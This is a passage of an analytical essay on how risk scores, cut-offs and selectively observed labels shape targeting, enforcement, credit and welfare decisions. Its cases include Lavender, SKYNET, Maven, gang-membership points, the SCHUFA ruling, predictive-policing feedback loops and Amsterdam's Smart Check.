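Public evidence therefore doesn't show whether the label became the working definition of a courier. The agency did score the model against its own earlier suspicions, and its written checks gave people little chance to overrule those suspicions. But the first part of the test requires decisions to follow from the label, and there is no public evidence that they did for SKYNET. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about how it used information on the people the program identified. Intelligence officers later told journalists how the Israeli army used scores from a system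 called Lavender, but no similar account of SKYNET seems to have appeared. Nobody outside the US government knows how many phones the keyword search added, whether the agency ever used the model beyond the experiment, or what it did about the 479 phones.

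## Scores and cut-offs in targeting and enforcement lists

The NSA's analysts looked at the 500 highest-scoring phones in Pakistan, but 500 was only a convenient number for an experiment. An agency that acts on a ranking has to choose a cut-off, and it will treat everyone above that cut-off as a member of the category. The lower the cut-off, the less the added people resemble the known members.

### Two cut-offs for one population

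In an invented population of one million people, 20,000 belong to an armed group. A model gives everyone a score, and members tend to score higher than non-members, although the two groups' scores overlap. The table compares two cut-offs.

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 10,000 (50%) | 15,000 (75%) |
| Non-members flagged | 4,900 (0.5%) | 29,400 (3%) |
| Total flagged | 14,900 | 44,400 |
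| Precision | 67% | 34% |

Lowering the cut-off makes the list three times as long but finds only 50% more members of the group. It adds 29,500 people who did nothing new to get on the list, and only 5,000 of them, about 17%, are members. The overall precision of 34% obscures this low share because it also counts the people above the original cut-off, who are more likely to be members.

Whether the lower cut-off is worth it depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. It adds 24,500 false alarms to find 5,000 more members, or 4.9 for each one. That makes sense only if missing a member is at least 4.9 times as bad as flagging someone who isn't one. More generally, let F be the harm of flagging a non-member, M the harm of missing a member, and p the probability that a particular person is a member. Flagging that person does less expected harm than leaving them alone when:

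p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If flagging a non-member is as bad as missing a member, the cut-off should be a probability of 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off should be 90%. For a credit check, the harm from a wrong flag might be an hour of somebody's time, but for an air strike on a house it includes the deaths of the person flagged and anyone else at home.

An agency can also change its results by redefining membership. Suppose 9,000 of the 29,400 non-members above the lower cut-off are police officers and civil defence workers, who do rescue work and fight fires. If the agency decides to count them as members, its measured precision rises from 34% to 54%, with the same people on the list.

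### What intelligence officers said about Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers have described both kinds of change in a system called Lavender, which they said the army used to choose people to kill in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported the officers' accounts in April 2024 in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. His investigation relied on six unnamed officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Guardian reported on Lavender the same day, but +972 had shared the accounts with it, according to Fortune (2024), so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation.

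The officers said that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*). The Guardian's *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), also citing intelligence sources, puts the number of potential targets at 37,000 at one stage.

The officers said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had picked a person. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source described staff as a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that he was male. Hamas's military wing has no women, so this check could catch a woman whom the system had wrongly marked, but not a male civilian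 such as a teacher.

Many reports, including *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover), give Lavender an error rate of 10%. According to Abraham's sources, the figure came from a manual check of several hundred people the system had marked, about 90% of whom were affiliated with Hamas. If so, Lavender had a precision of 90%, and about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked were marked wrongly. The 10% cannot be a false alarm rate, because 10% of Gaza's roughly two million residents would be far more than 37,000.

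If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true precision could be between about 86% and 93%. The precision figure depends more on what the checkers counted as affiliation. An officer who had worked with the data scientists told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the term as loosely, they would have recorded a civil defence worker as a correct answer.

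Another source said that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for what a Hamas operative was. When the definition was broad, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The remark could refer to the cut-off, the training labels or both, and the officers' accounts don't make clear which. Either way, a precision of 90% measured at one setting doesn't apply at a looser one. In the invented population, a check at the higher cut-off would have found a precision of 67%, and officials who kept quoting that figure after lowering the cut-off would have overstated the precision by a factor of two.

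The length of the list doesn't show whether the people on it are militants. The Israeli military says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, so 37,000 is a believable total, but a list of that length could still contain the wrong names.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. Its fullest public answer is a web page (IDF, 2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. There the IDF calls two media claims "completely false": that Lavender and a related tool, Habsora, use artificial intelligence to select targets autonomously, and that the army uses them to strike targets in breach of international law.

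The IDF says Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives of armed organisations in Gaza, and that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data. According to the IDF, Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, and analysts may not treat someone as a lawful target just because he is in the database. The IDF also says its tools produce no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise get, and it believes that they make mistakes less likely.

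The IDF also says that a trained analyst must identify each target under a binding procedure, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after assessing the expected military advantage and the expected harm to civilians for that particular strike. According to the IDF, the procedure allows analysts to propose only members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in hostilities.

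Under those rules, a high score would not be enough to make anyone a target, and a civil defence worker who did neither of these things would be a civilian. The officers Abraham quoted did not dispute that a person approved each strike, but complained that the approval took seconds and involved almost no evidence. Under pressure, staff could ignore the procedure the IDF describes, but the two accounts still cannot both be right about what the army authorised, because the officers said they had official permission to adopt the lists without a thorough check.

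The IDF has not published figures that could settle this, such as how long analysts spent on each name or how many names they rejected. A rejection rate of 30% would be good evidence that analysts could overrule the system, and a rate near zero would suggest they rarely did. Six people who knew the work gave detailed accounts, but outsiders cannot check who they were or how much of the operation they saw. Human Rights Watch examined four Israeli military tools in 2024 but could not document when and where the army used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

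If the officers are right, the score came close to being the working definition of a militant during those weeks, whereas on the IDF's account it was a research aid. The public evidence suggests some real reliance on the scores, because the officers' accounts are specific, but it doesn't show how many strikes depended on them.

The two sides also disagree about whether the army predicts membership. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the army denied using artificial intelligence to identify operatives. But Human Rights Watch found a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was "either Lavender or another tool" with the same underlying technology.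 If it was another tool, the description of Lavender as a database could still be accurate.

### Learning from known members and everyone else

The tool in the presentation used positive-unlabelled learning, which is meant for data with some known members of a category and many people whose status is unknown. The method allows that some unlabelled people may also be members. In the invented population, if the agency knows 2,000 of the 20,000 members, the other 18,000 are among the unlabelled.

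A model can learn from such data how likely a person with features x is to be labelled. If every labelled person really is a member, then:

p(labelled|x) = p(member|x) × p(labelled|member, x)

The last term is the chance that the agency already knows about a member with those features. If the labelled members are a random sample of all members, this chance is the same for everyone. Call it c. Dividing by c gives the probability the agency wants:

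p(member|x) = p(labelled|x) / c

Here c is 2,000 divided by 20,000, or 0.1, so someone whose features give them a 4% chance of being labelled has a 40% chance of being a member. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published this result in 2008, along with ways to estimate c when nobody knows how many members there are. One is to set aside some known members and average the model's scores for them, which works if members are easy to tell apart from everyone else. An agency that only needs a ranking does not need to estimate c, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

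This is a clever way to learn from incomplete labels, and Human Rights Watch's objection that it depends largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is too broad. The mathematics is sound if the labelled members are a random sample. An intelligence agency's list of known militants almost certainly isn't one, because the agency finds people through the phones it can intercept, its informants and the places it watches.

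Suppose half of the 20,000 members use phones the agency can easily monitor, and it knows 18% of them. The other half avoid phones, and it knows 2%. On average it knows 10%, so c is still 0.1. Suppose also that two people each have a 40% chance of being members, one who uses these phones and one who avoids phones. Their chances of being labelled are 7.2% and 0.8%. After dividing by 0.1, the agency would estimate their chances of membership at 72% and 8%. With a cut-off of 50%, it would flag only the person whose phone it can easily monitor.

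When a model is trained on people an agency already suspects, its score measures how much a person resembles them. If the agency used the score to find more suspects and added them to the training data, the model would learn the same pattern again, unless investigators had other evidence about each new person.

Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose the population has 3,000 civil defence workers, none of them members, and their phone records make them easy to recognise. If the agency labels 300 of them as operatives in its training data, a worker has a 10% chance of being labelled. Dividing by 0.1 turns that into an estimated 100% chance of membership for all 3,000. The 300 wrong labels would be enough to produce this result, without an explicit rule that civil defence workers are militants. This is why the officer's claim about Lavender's training data is so serious, if it is true.

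The features can also change meaning after training. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, which describes a "target machine" very similar to Lavender. Sariel's signs of suspicion include being in a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Few people change address repeatedly in peacetime, but on 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than one million people to leave northern Gaza. A model that still treated frequent moves as suspicious would have raised the scores of families who followed that order. Nobody outside the army knows whether Lavender used this feature or whether its developers adjusted for the evacuation.

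### Eight points for membership of a gang

A list can have a cut-off without any machine learning. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, against the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, and his administration used the law to fly more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a government form called the Alien Enemy Validation Guide as evidence in *J.G.G. v. Trump*, the lawsuit over those removals.

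Under the guide, immigration officers add up points. Someone who admits membership to a law enforcement officer gets ten. Tattoos "denoting membership/loyalty" to the gang are worth four, and so are logos or clothing known to indicate allegiance. Eight points make the person a validated member, and at six or seven the decision goes to a supervisor and government lawyers. A tattoo and an item of clothing could add up to eight, but officers must consult a supervisor and lawyers if all the points come from symbols and associations.

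Robert Cerna, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement official, said in a sworn declaration that agents had vetted each person and had not relied on tattoos, hand gestures or social media posts alone. The Department of Homeland Security said its intelligence assessments went beyond a single tattoo and that it was confident in them.

The government sent Jerce Reyes Barrios, a professional footballer, to El Salvador. His lawyer said in a declaration that officials had relied on a tattoo of a crown above a football and a photograph of a hand gesture. She said the tattoo was modelled on the logo of Real Madrid, his favourite team. The department insisted that he belonged to the gang and that his social media supported this.

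Points like these have a sound statistical basis if they are well chosen. The odds of membership after seeing a sign equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio of the sign's frequency among members to its frequency among non-members. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each sign can have a fixed number of points. A sign equally common in both groups should get none. Experts on Tren de Aragua have said the gang does not use tattoos to mark its members. If they are right, crown and rose tattoos should get roughly zero points rather than four.

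Adding points also assumes that the signs are independent among members and among non-members. In an invented example, 1% of the people officers examine are members, and a tattoo is three times as common among members as among non-members. Seeing the tattoo raises the chance of membership to 2.9%. If a shirt is also three times as common among members, and the two signs are independent within each group, seeing both raises the chance to 8.3%. But if everyone with the tattoo also buys the shirt because they support the same team, the shirt adds no information and the chance stays at 2.9%, even though the form would award points for both.

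The guide gives no error rate for its cut-off of eight. To calculate one, officers would need a group of people whose membership they had established in some other way. Cerna acknowledged that many of those removed had no criminal record in the United States, which he attributed to their short time in the country. He also argued that the lack of specific information about each person highlighted the risk they posed. By that reasoning, a clean record cannot count in anyone's favour, even though it is one of the few kinds of evidence that might have overruled the points.

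In April 2025 the US Supreme Court held that people facing removal under the act must have notice and a chance to challenge it in court, which the men already in El Salvador had not had. In court, a person can contest the label before it takes effect, for example by showing the judge a photograph of Real Madrid's logo.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Agencies that produce scores often say that somebody else makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA what the score was based on, but the company gave only general information because it regarded the calculation as a trade secret.

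The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it did not make such decisions because it only calculated a probability and the bank decided whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

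The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to meet the rules for automated decisions and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, such as a national law that authorises it with suitable safeguards. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law did so.

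The ruling concerns how a lender uses a score after receiving it. If a bank employee reads the file but refuses nearly everyone below a certain number, the score is still more than advice. This is close to the first part of the test for an operative definition, which is whether decisions follow the label. The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate, and a score on which a lender draws strongly might predict repayment very well.

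The GDPR does not govern armies in wartime, so the judgment has no legal bearing on Lavender. Its reasoning still helps in assessing the IDF's statement that the database can't be the *sole* basis for identifying a target. An analyst can satisfy a rule against sole reliance by adding one further check, even one that almost never changes the result. The Court asked how strongly the decision depends on the score. Answering that for Lavender would require the rejection figures, which the IDF has not released.

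### American doctrine and the evidence on Maven

The United States has a similar dispute about human approval. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article that NDTV republished, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without releasing it. The new text describes current practice as a "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, but it also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and leaves them responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

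A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its separate policy on autonomous weapons. In mid-September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still treated the department's 2023 directive as in force. That directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify how much time or evidence the person needs. At a congressional hearing covered in the article, Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

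The main American system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to detect objects in drone footage. Its defenders say it makes strikes more precise. The best public attempt to test this is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, where the army introduced it in December 2017.

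According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, and its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

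These figures can't show that Maven caused the extra deaths. Shortly before Maven's introduction, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the standard for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But the figures make it harder to claim that Maven has been shown to protect civilians.

A system like Maven can contribute to a death without misidentifying anything. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the American military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm worker called Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. On his account, the software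 correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating the people inside it as a threat.

A strike on 28 February 2026 hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the building was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the military had made the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Former officials blamed the error on people feeding outdated data to Maven, not on AI. If the data was outdated, the label "military site" was correct when recorded but had been wrong for about a decade. The school had a public website, but nobody used it to correct the record before the strike.

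Such errors have also become harder to find afterwards. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding the platform that managed its data on the subject.

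## When decisions produce the labels that justify them

An organisation's decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can see, so even a careful organisation can miss its mistakes. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. Police find drugs on the streets they patrol, and welfare investigators find fraud among the people they investigate. A model trained on such records partly learns where the organisation has been looking. If its predictions guide where the organisation looks next, the new labels will tend to match them.

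### Outcomes that nobody sees

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. In the notation of *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023):

Y = Y\* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0

A case gets a label only when a judge grants bail, a bank approves a loan or an employer hires someone. Every recorded label is correct, unlike medical spending used as a label for medical need, but the cases with labels differ from the cases without them.

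Suppose 100 people with no credit history apply for a loan. The loan officer lends to 20 who convince her in conversation that their jobs are secure, and one of them defaults. Of the 80 she refuses, 24 would have defaulted. In the bank's records, the default rate for people with no credit history is 5%, but it would have been 25% if she had lent to all 100. A model trained on those records would underestimate the risk of lending to the whole group, and more loans chosen by the same officer would keep the recorded rate near 5%.

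Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). A test can look more or less accurate than it is if only some patients, such as those who already seemed ill, get the definitive examination. Child protection has the problem too, because hotline staff learn whether a child was maltreated only in the cases they decide to investigate. In the simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), every method that learned from outcomes performed worse when the labels were restricted in this way.

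Statistical corrections need strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets an exact answer by assuming that the recorded features account for who was selected and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The loan officer's conversations break the first assumption because the bank has no record of what she learned from them. A rule against lending to some group breaks the second. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision maker knew.

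A random sample gives a more direct check, and the Dutch city of Rotterdam had one. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model and its training data for *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. About half the people in the data had a recorded "illegality", compared with about 21% of the recipients the city had picked at random.

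Rotterdam's training data combined the random sample with people whom the city had investigated for other reasons, including anonymous tips, campaigns aimed at particular groups and the model's own scores. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age affected the score more than any other feature. The city retrained the model every year, so earlier choices about whom to investigate could influence later scores. The city suspended the system in 2021 after its own tests found bias that it could not remove.

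### Predictions that change the outcome

A decision can also change the outcome that a model is supposed to predict. Suppose doctors send all patients with a certain heart reading to intensive care, where 5% die, although 30% would have died without it. A model trained on the hospital's records learns that these patients have a 5% risk of death. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who needs intensive care, it may send future patients with the same reading to an ordinary ward. The labels accurately recorded whether patients survived with intensive care, but the hospital needed to know whether they would survive without it.

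Treatment can make patients look safer than they were, and a decision can also make a prediction come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Conversely, if a police patrol deters a predicted burglary, the forecast may have been right but will look like a false alarm.

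### Patrols and a two-colour urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled predictive policing as draws from an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A, and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

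Ideally, each district would get the same share of patrols as it has of crime. Suppose A and B have equal amounts of crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Leaving out days when the officer finds nothing, the first four draws might go like this:

| Draw | Chance of red | Ball drawn | Urn afterwards | Patrol share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 red, 1 black | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | Red | 2 red, 1 black | 67% |
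| 2 | 67% | Red | 3 red, 1 black | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | Black | 3 red, 2 black | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | Red | 4 red, 2 black | 67% |

A now gets two-thirds of the patrols, and the records seem to justify this, since three of the four crimes the officer found were in A. A different draw on the first morning could have favoured B. A's share settles as the urn fills, because each new ball changes it less, but from a start of one ball each, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

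A longer history reduces the role of luck but preserves any bias it contains. Ensign and colleagues took starting counts of 609 and 379 from police records for the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. If those districts had equal crime rates, each should have a 50% share. But in a plain urn starting from those counts, the share of the district with the higher count would very probably settle between 58% and 65%.

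If crime rates differ, the officer ends up going to only one district. Ensign and colleagues prove that this district is B when a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. When B has half the balls in the urn, it gets 52.4% of the new ones on average, which is also its true share of crime. But once it has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 54.8% of the new ones. B's odds among new balls are always 1.1 times its odds in the urn, so no split between the two districts can last.

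This result can take a very long time to appear. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and grows at the average rate, B reaches 90% only after trillions of recorded crimes. The loop runs much faster in systems that discard old records. In their Oakland simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model came to assign all the police to the district with the most incidents, although that district's correct share was 56.7%.

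Residents' reports weaken the loop because people report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports carry half the weight and match the true crime rates, B's share in the 10% and 11% example settles at 53.6% instead of 100%, and the leading Oakland district's share settles at about 60%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error, but the remaining errors of one and three percentage points would be hard to notice in a real police department.

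Their simulations of PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other cities used to predict where crime would happen, were less reassuring. The program assumes that crimes, like earthquakes, tend to have aftershocks nearby, and it learns only from recorded incidents. The share of patrols it sent to each area varied wildly from one simulated year to the next, and it seemed prone to runaway feedback even when residents reported many crimes.

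### Throwing away some of the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. After finding a crime, the officer draws another ball and adds a new one only if its colour differs from that of the ball just drawn. If B has 90% of the balls, the officer goes there 90% of the time but counts only 10% of the crimes found there, and goes to A 10% of the time but counts 90% of the crimes. The difference in visits cancels out, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, and new balls are added in the ratio of the crime rates, 11 to 10.

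A police department could apply this correction without access to PredPol's code, by filtering the records it feeds into the program. In simulations, the corrected version gave noisy results that fluctuated around the right split. The department would not need to filter records from residents, because they do not depend on where the officer went.

The correction works only if officers record crime at the rate it occurs. Suppose both districts have a 10% crime rate, but officers record all the crime they find in B and only half of what they find in A. The corrected urn then learns rates of 5% for A and 10% for B, and sends two-thirds of the patrols to B. The correction removes the effect of how often police visit each district, but not the effect of what they choose to record. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime.

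### Oakland and PredPol's reply

The concern about PredPol came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, described in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They gave a public version of PredPol's algorithm Oakland's police records of drug crime from 2010 and had it predict where drug crime would occur in 2011. For comparison, they estimated from survey data where people used drugs. According to the American Mathematical Society's account, residents across the city were likely to use drugs at about the same rate, but some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas. These neighbourhoods also had more non-white and low-income residents.

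The Markup (2021) reported that the algorithm would have disproportionately sent police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac simulated police finding more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol said that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This reply is strong because victims report car thefts to the police, so records of car theft depend less on where officers go. The urn model suggests that the loop would then be much weaker. Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had also used a version of the Oakland police's crime reports.

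Two years later, PredPol's founders published field evidence from Los Angeles. According to The Markup, they found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts had chosen the areas to patrol. This counts against the claim that the software made policing more biased. But the analysts could have overlooked the same crimes that were missing from the police records, so similar results don't show that either one sent patrols where crime was happening. Lum and Isaac's simulation shows that the loop can happen with drug records, but this kind of comparison can't show how far it happened in a real city.

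### Models that fit the data they cause

Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of such loops. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when an organisation uses that model. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

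Here Z is a case with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the error on that case. A model is *performatively stable* if it fits the data that result from its own use at least as well as any other model would. Retraining on those data gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their equations also fit an invented bank. Without any model, 70% of the bank's customers with no savings would pay late, as would 30% of those with savings. The bank sets interest rates based on its predictions. For every ten points a prediction is above or below 50%, the resulting interest rate raises or lowers the share who pay late by two points. The first model predicts 70% for customers without savings, so the bank charges them more, and 74% pay late. A retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% pay late. After a few more rounds, both figures reach 75% and stay there.

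The bank's own interest rates caused five percentage points of the 75% late-payment rate. The bank could still report that its model is perfectly calibrated, since the model predicts that 75% will pay late and 75% do.

In this example, each round of retraining cuts the remaining distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was. More generally, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this condition for retraining to converge to a single stable point:

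ε < γ / β

The number ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes with the model or the data. When the condition holds, any change in the model leads to a smaller change at the next retraining, so the changes shrink toward zero. If the data react too strongly, retraining may never converge.

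Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model, even by the model's own measure of error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases, including some that satisfy the condition for convergence, in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of any model. The model with the lowest risk can also be worse for the people it scores. In the bank example, that model predicts that 83% of customers without savings will pay late, and about 77% do. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it pushes more customers into paying late, and an outcome is easier to predict when a large majority of people have it.

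These definitions don't include the construct, which is what the label is meant to measure. If a police department records crime only where it patrols and has stopped patrolling district A, a model that predicts no recorded crime in A will be right every day. Retraining on those records will give the department no reason to change the prediction, no matter how much crime occurs in A.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a different kind of loop, which he called the *looping effect*. When people learn that experts regard them as a certain kind of person, they begin to think of themselves differently and change how they act, so the experts have to revise their description. One of his main examples was multiple personality. As psychiatrists and the media described the condition, more patients showed the symptoms, and the symptoms changed.

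In the urn, by contrast, only the records change, not the districts' crime rates. Perdomo and colleagues' framework can include people who respond to a model, such as applicants who change their behaviour to get a better score. But it assumes that using the same model at two times produces the same data. Hacking's account gives reason to doubt this, because someone who has lived with a label for years may not return to how they were. People's responses can also make a label more accurate. If a school treats a pupil as a troublemaker and the pupil becomes one, the label is now true, but it was not evidence about the pupil when the school applied it.

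### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid the problems Rotterdam had encountered. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding problems in a larger share of those cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, give an unusually full account of the project because the city disclosed its code and ran tests for the journalists.

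The positive label was "investigation worthy", which is broader than fraud. The city took its training examples from about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half the training examples had the positive label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people for investigation. A council representing benefit recipients said about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model used 15 features, not including gender, nationality or age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

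Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This could reveal false alarms, but reinvestigating only flagged cases could not reveal the ones the model had missed. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
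|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but the model was more often right when it flagged them. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Every measure except the share flagged depends on investigators' judgements of who was worth investigating. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some flags counted as correct were false alarms, and equalising the figures would not have corrected this.

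To reduce the difference, the city reweighted the past cases used in training, giving less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western nationalities. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and in the city's internal tests it appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which is plausible because more than half the cases in the model's training data were positive.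 That doesn't explain the reversed bias, though chance may account for part of it, since the groups within the 1,600 applications were fairly small.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, though the project's manager had wanted perhaps another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to a biased process was also a decision.

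Employees made the final decision on every application that Smart Check screened. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city could therefore overrule the label, and could find out from the pilot that the model did not work. The entry, updated in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still includes the claim that the model can judge applications better than staff.

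### How armies classify the dead

An army that chose targets with a system such as Lavender could measure the system's precision by identifying the dead, but only if the people identifying them did not assume that the army had chosen correctly. Suppose a strike kills its intended target and nine unknown men, and the army counts every man as an enemy unless evidence clears him. If evidence later clears one of the nine, the records will show nine enemies and one civilian, although the army has identified only one enemy.

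In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration used a similar rule for drone strikes. According to several officials, the administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants "unless there is explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent". Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, because people found with a senior al-Qaeda member were probably involved. That may be true of some of them, but labels based on this assumption are a poor way to measure how often it is right.

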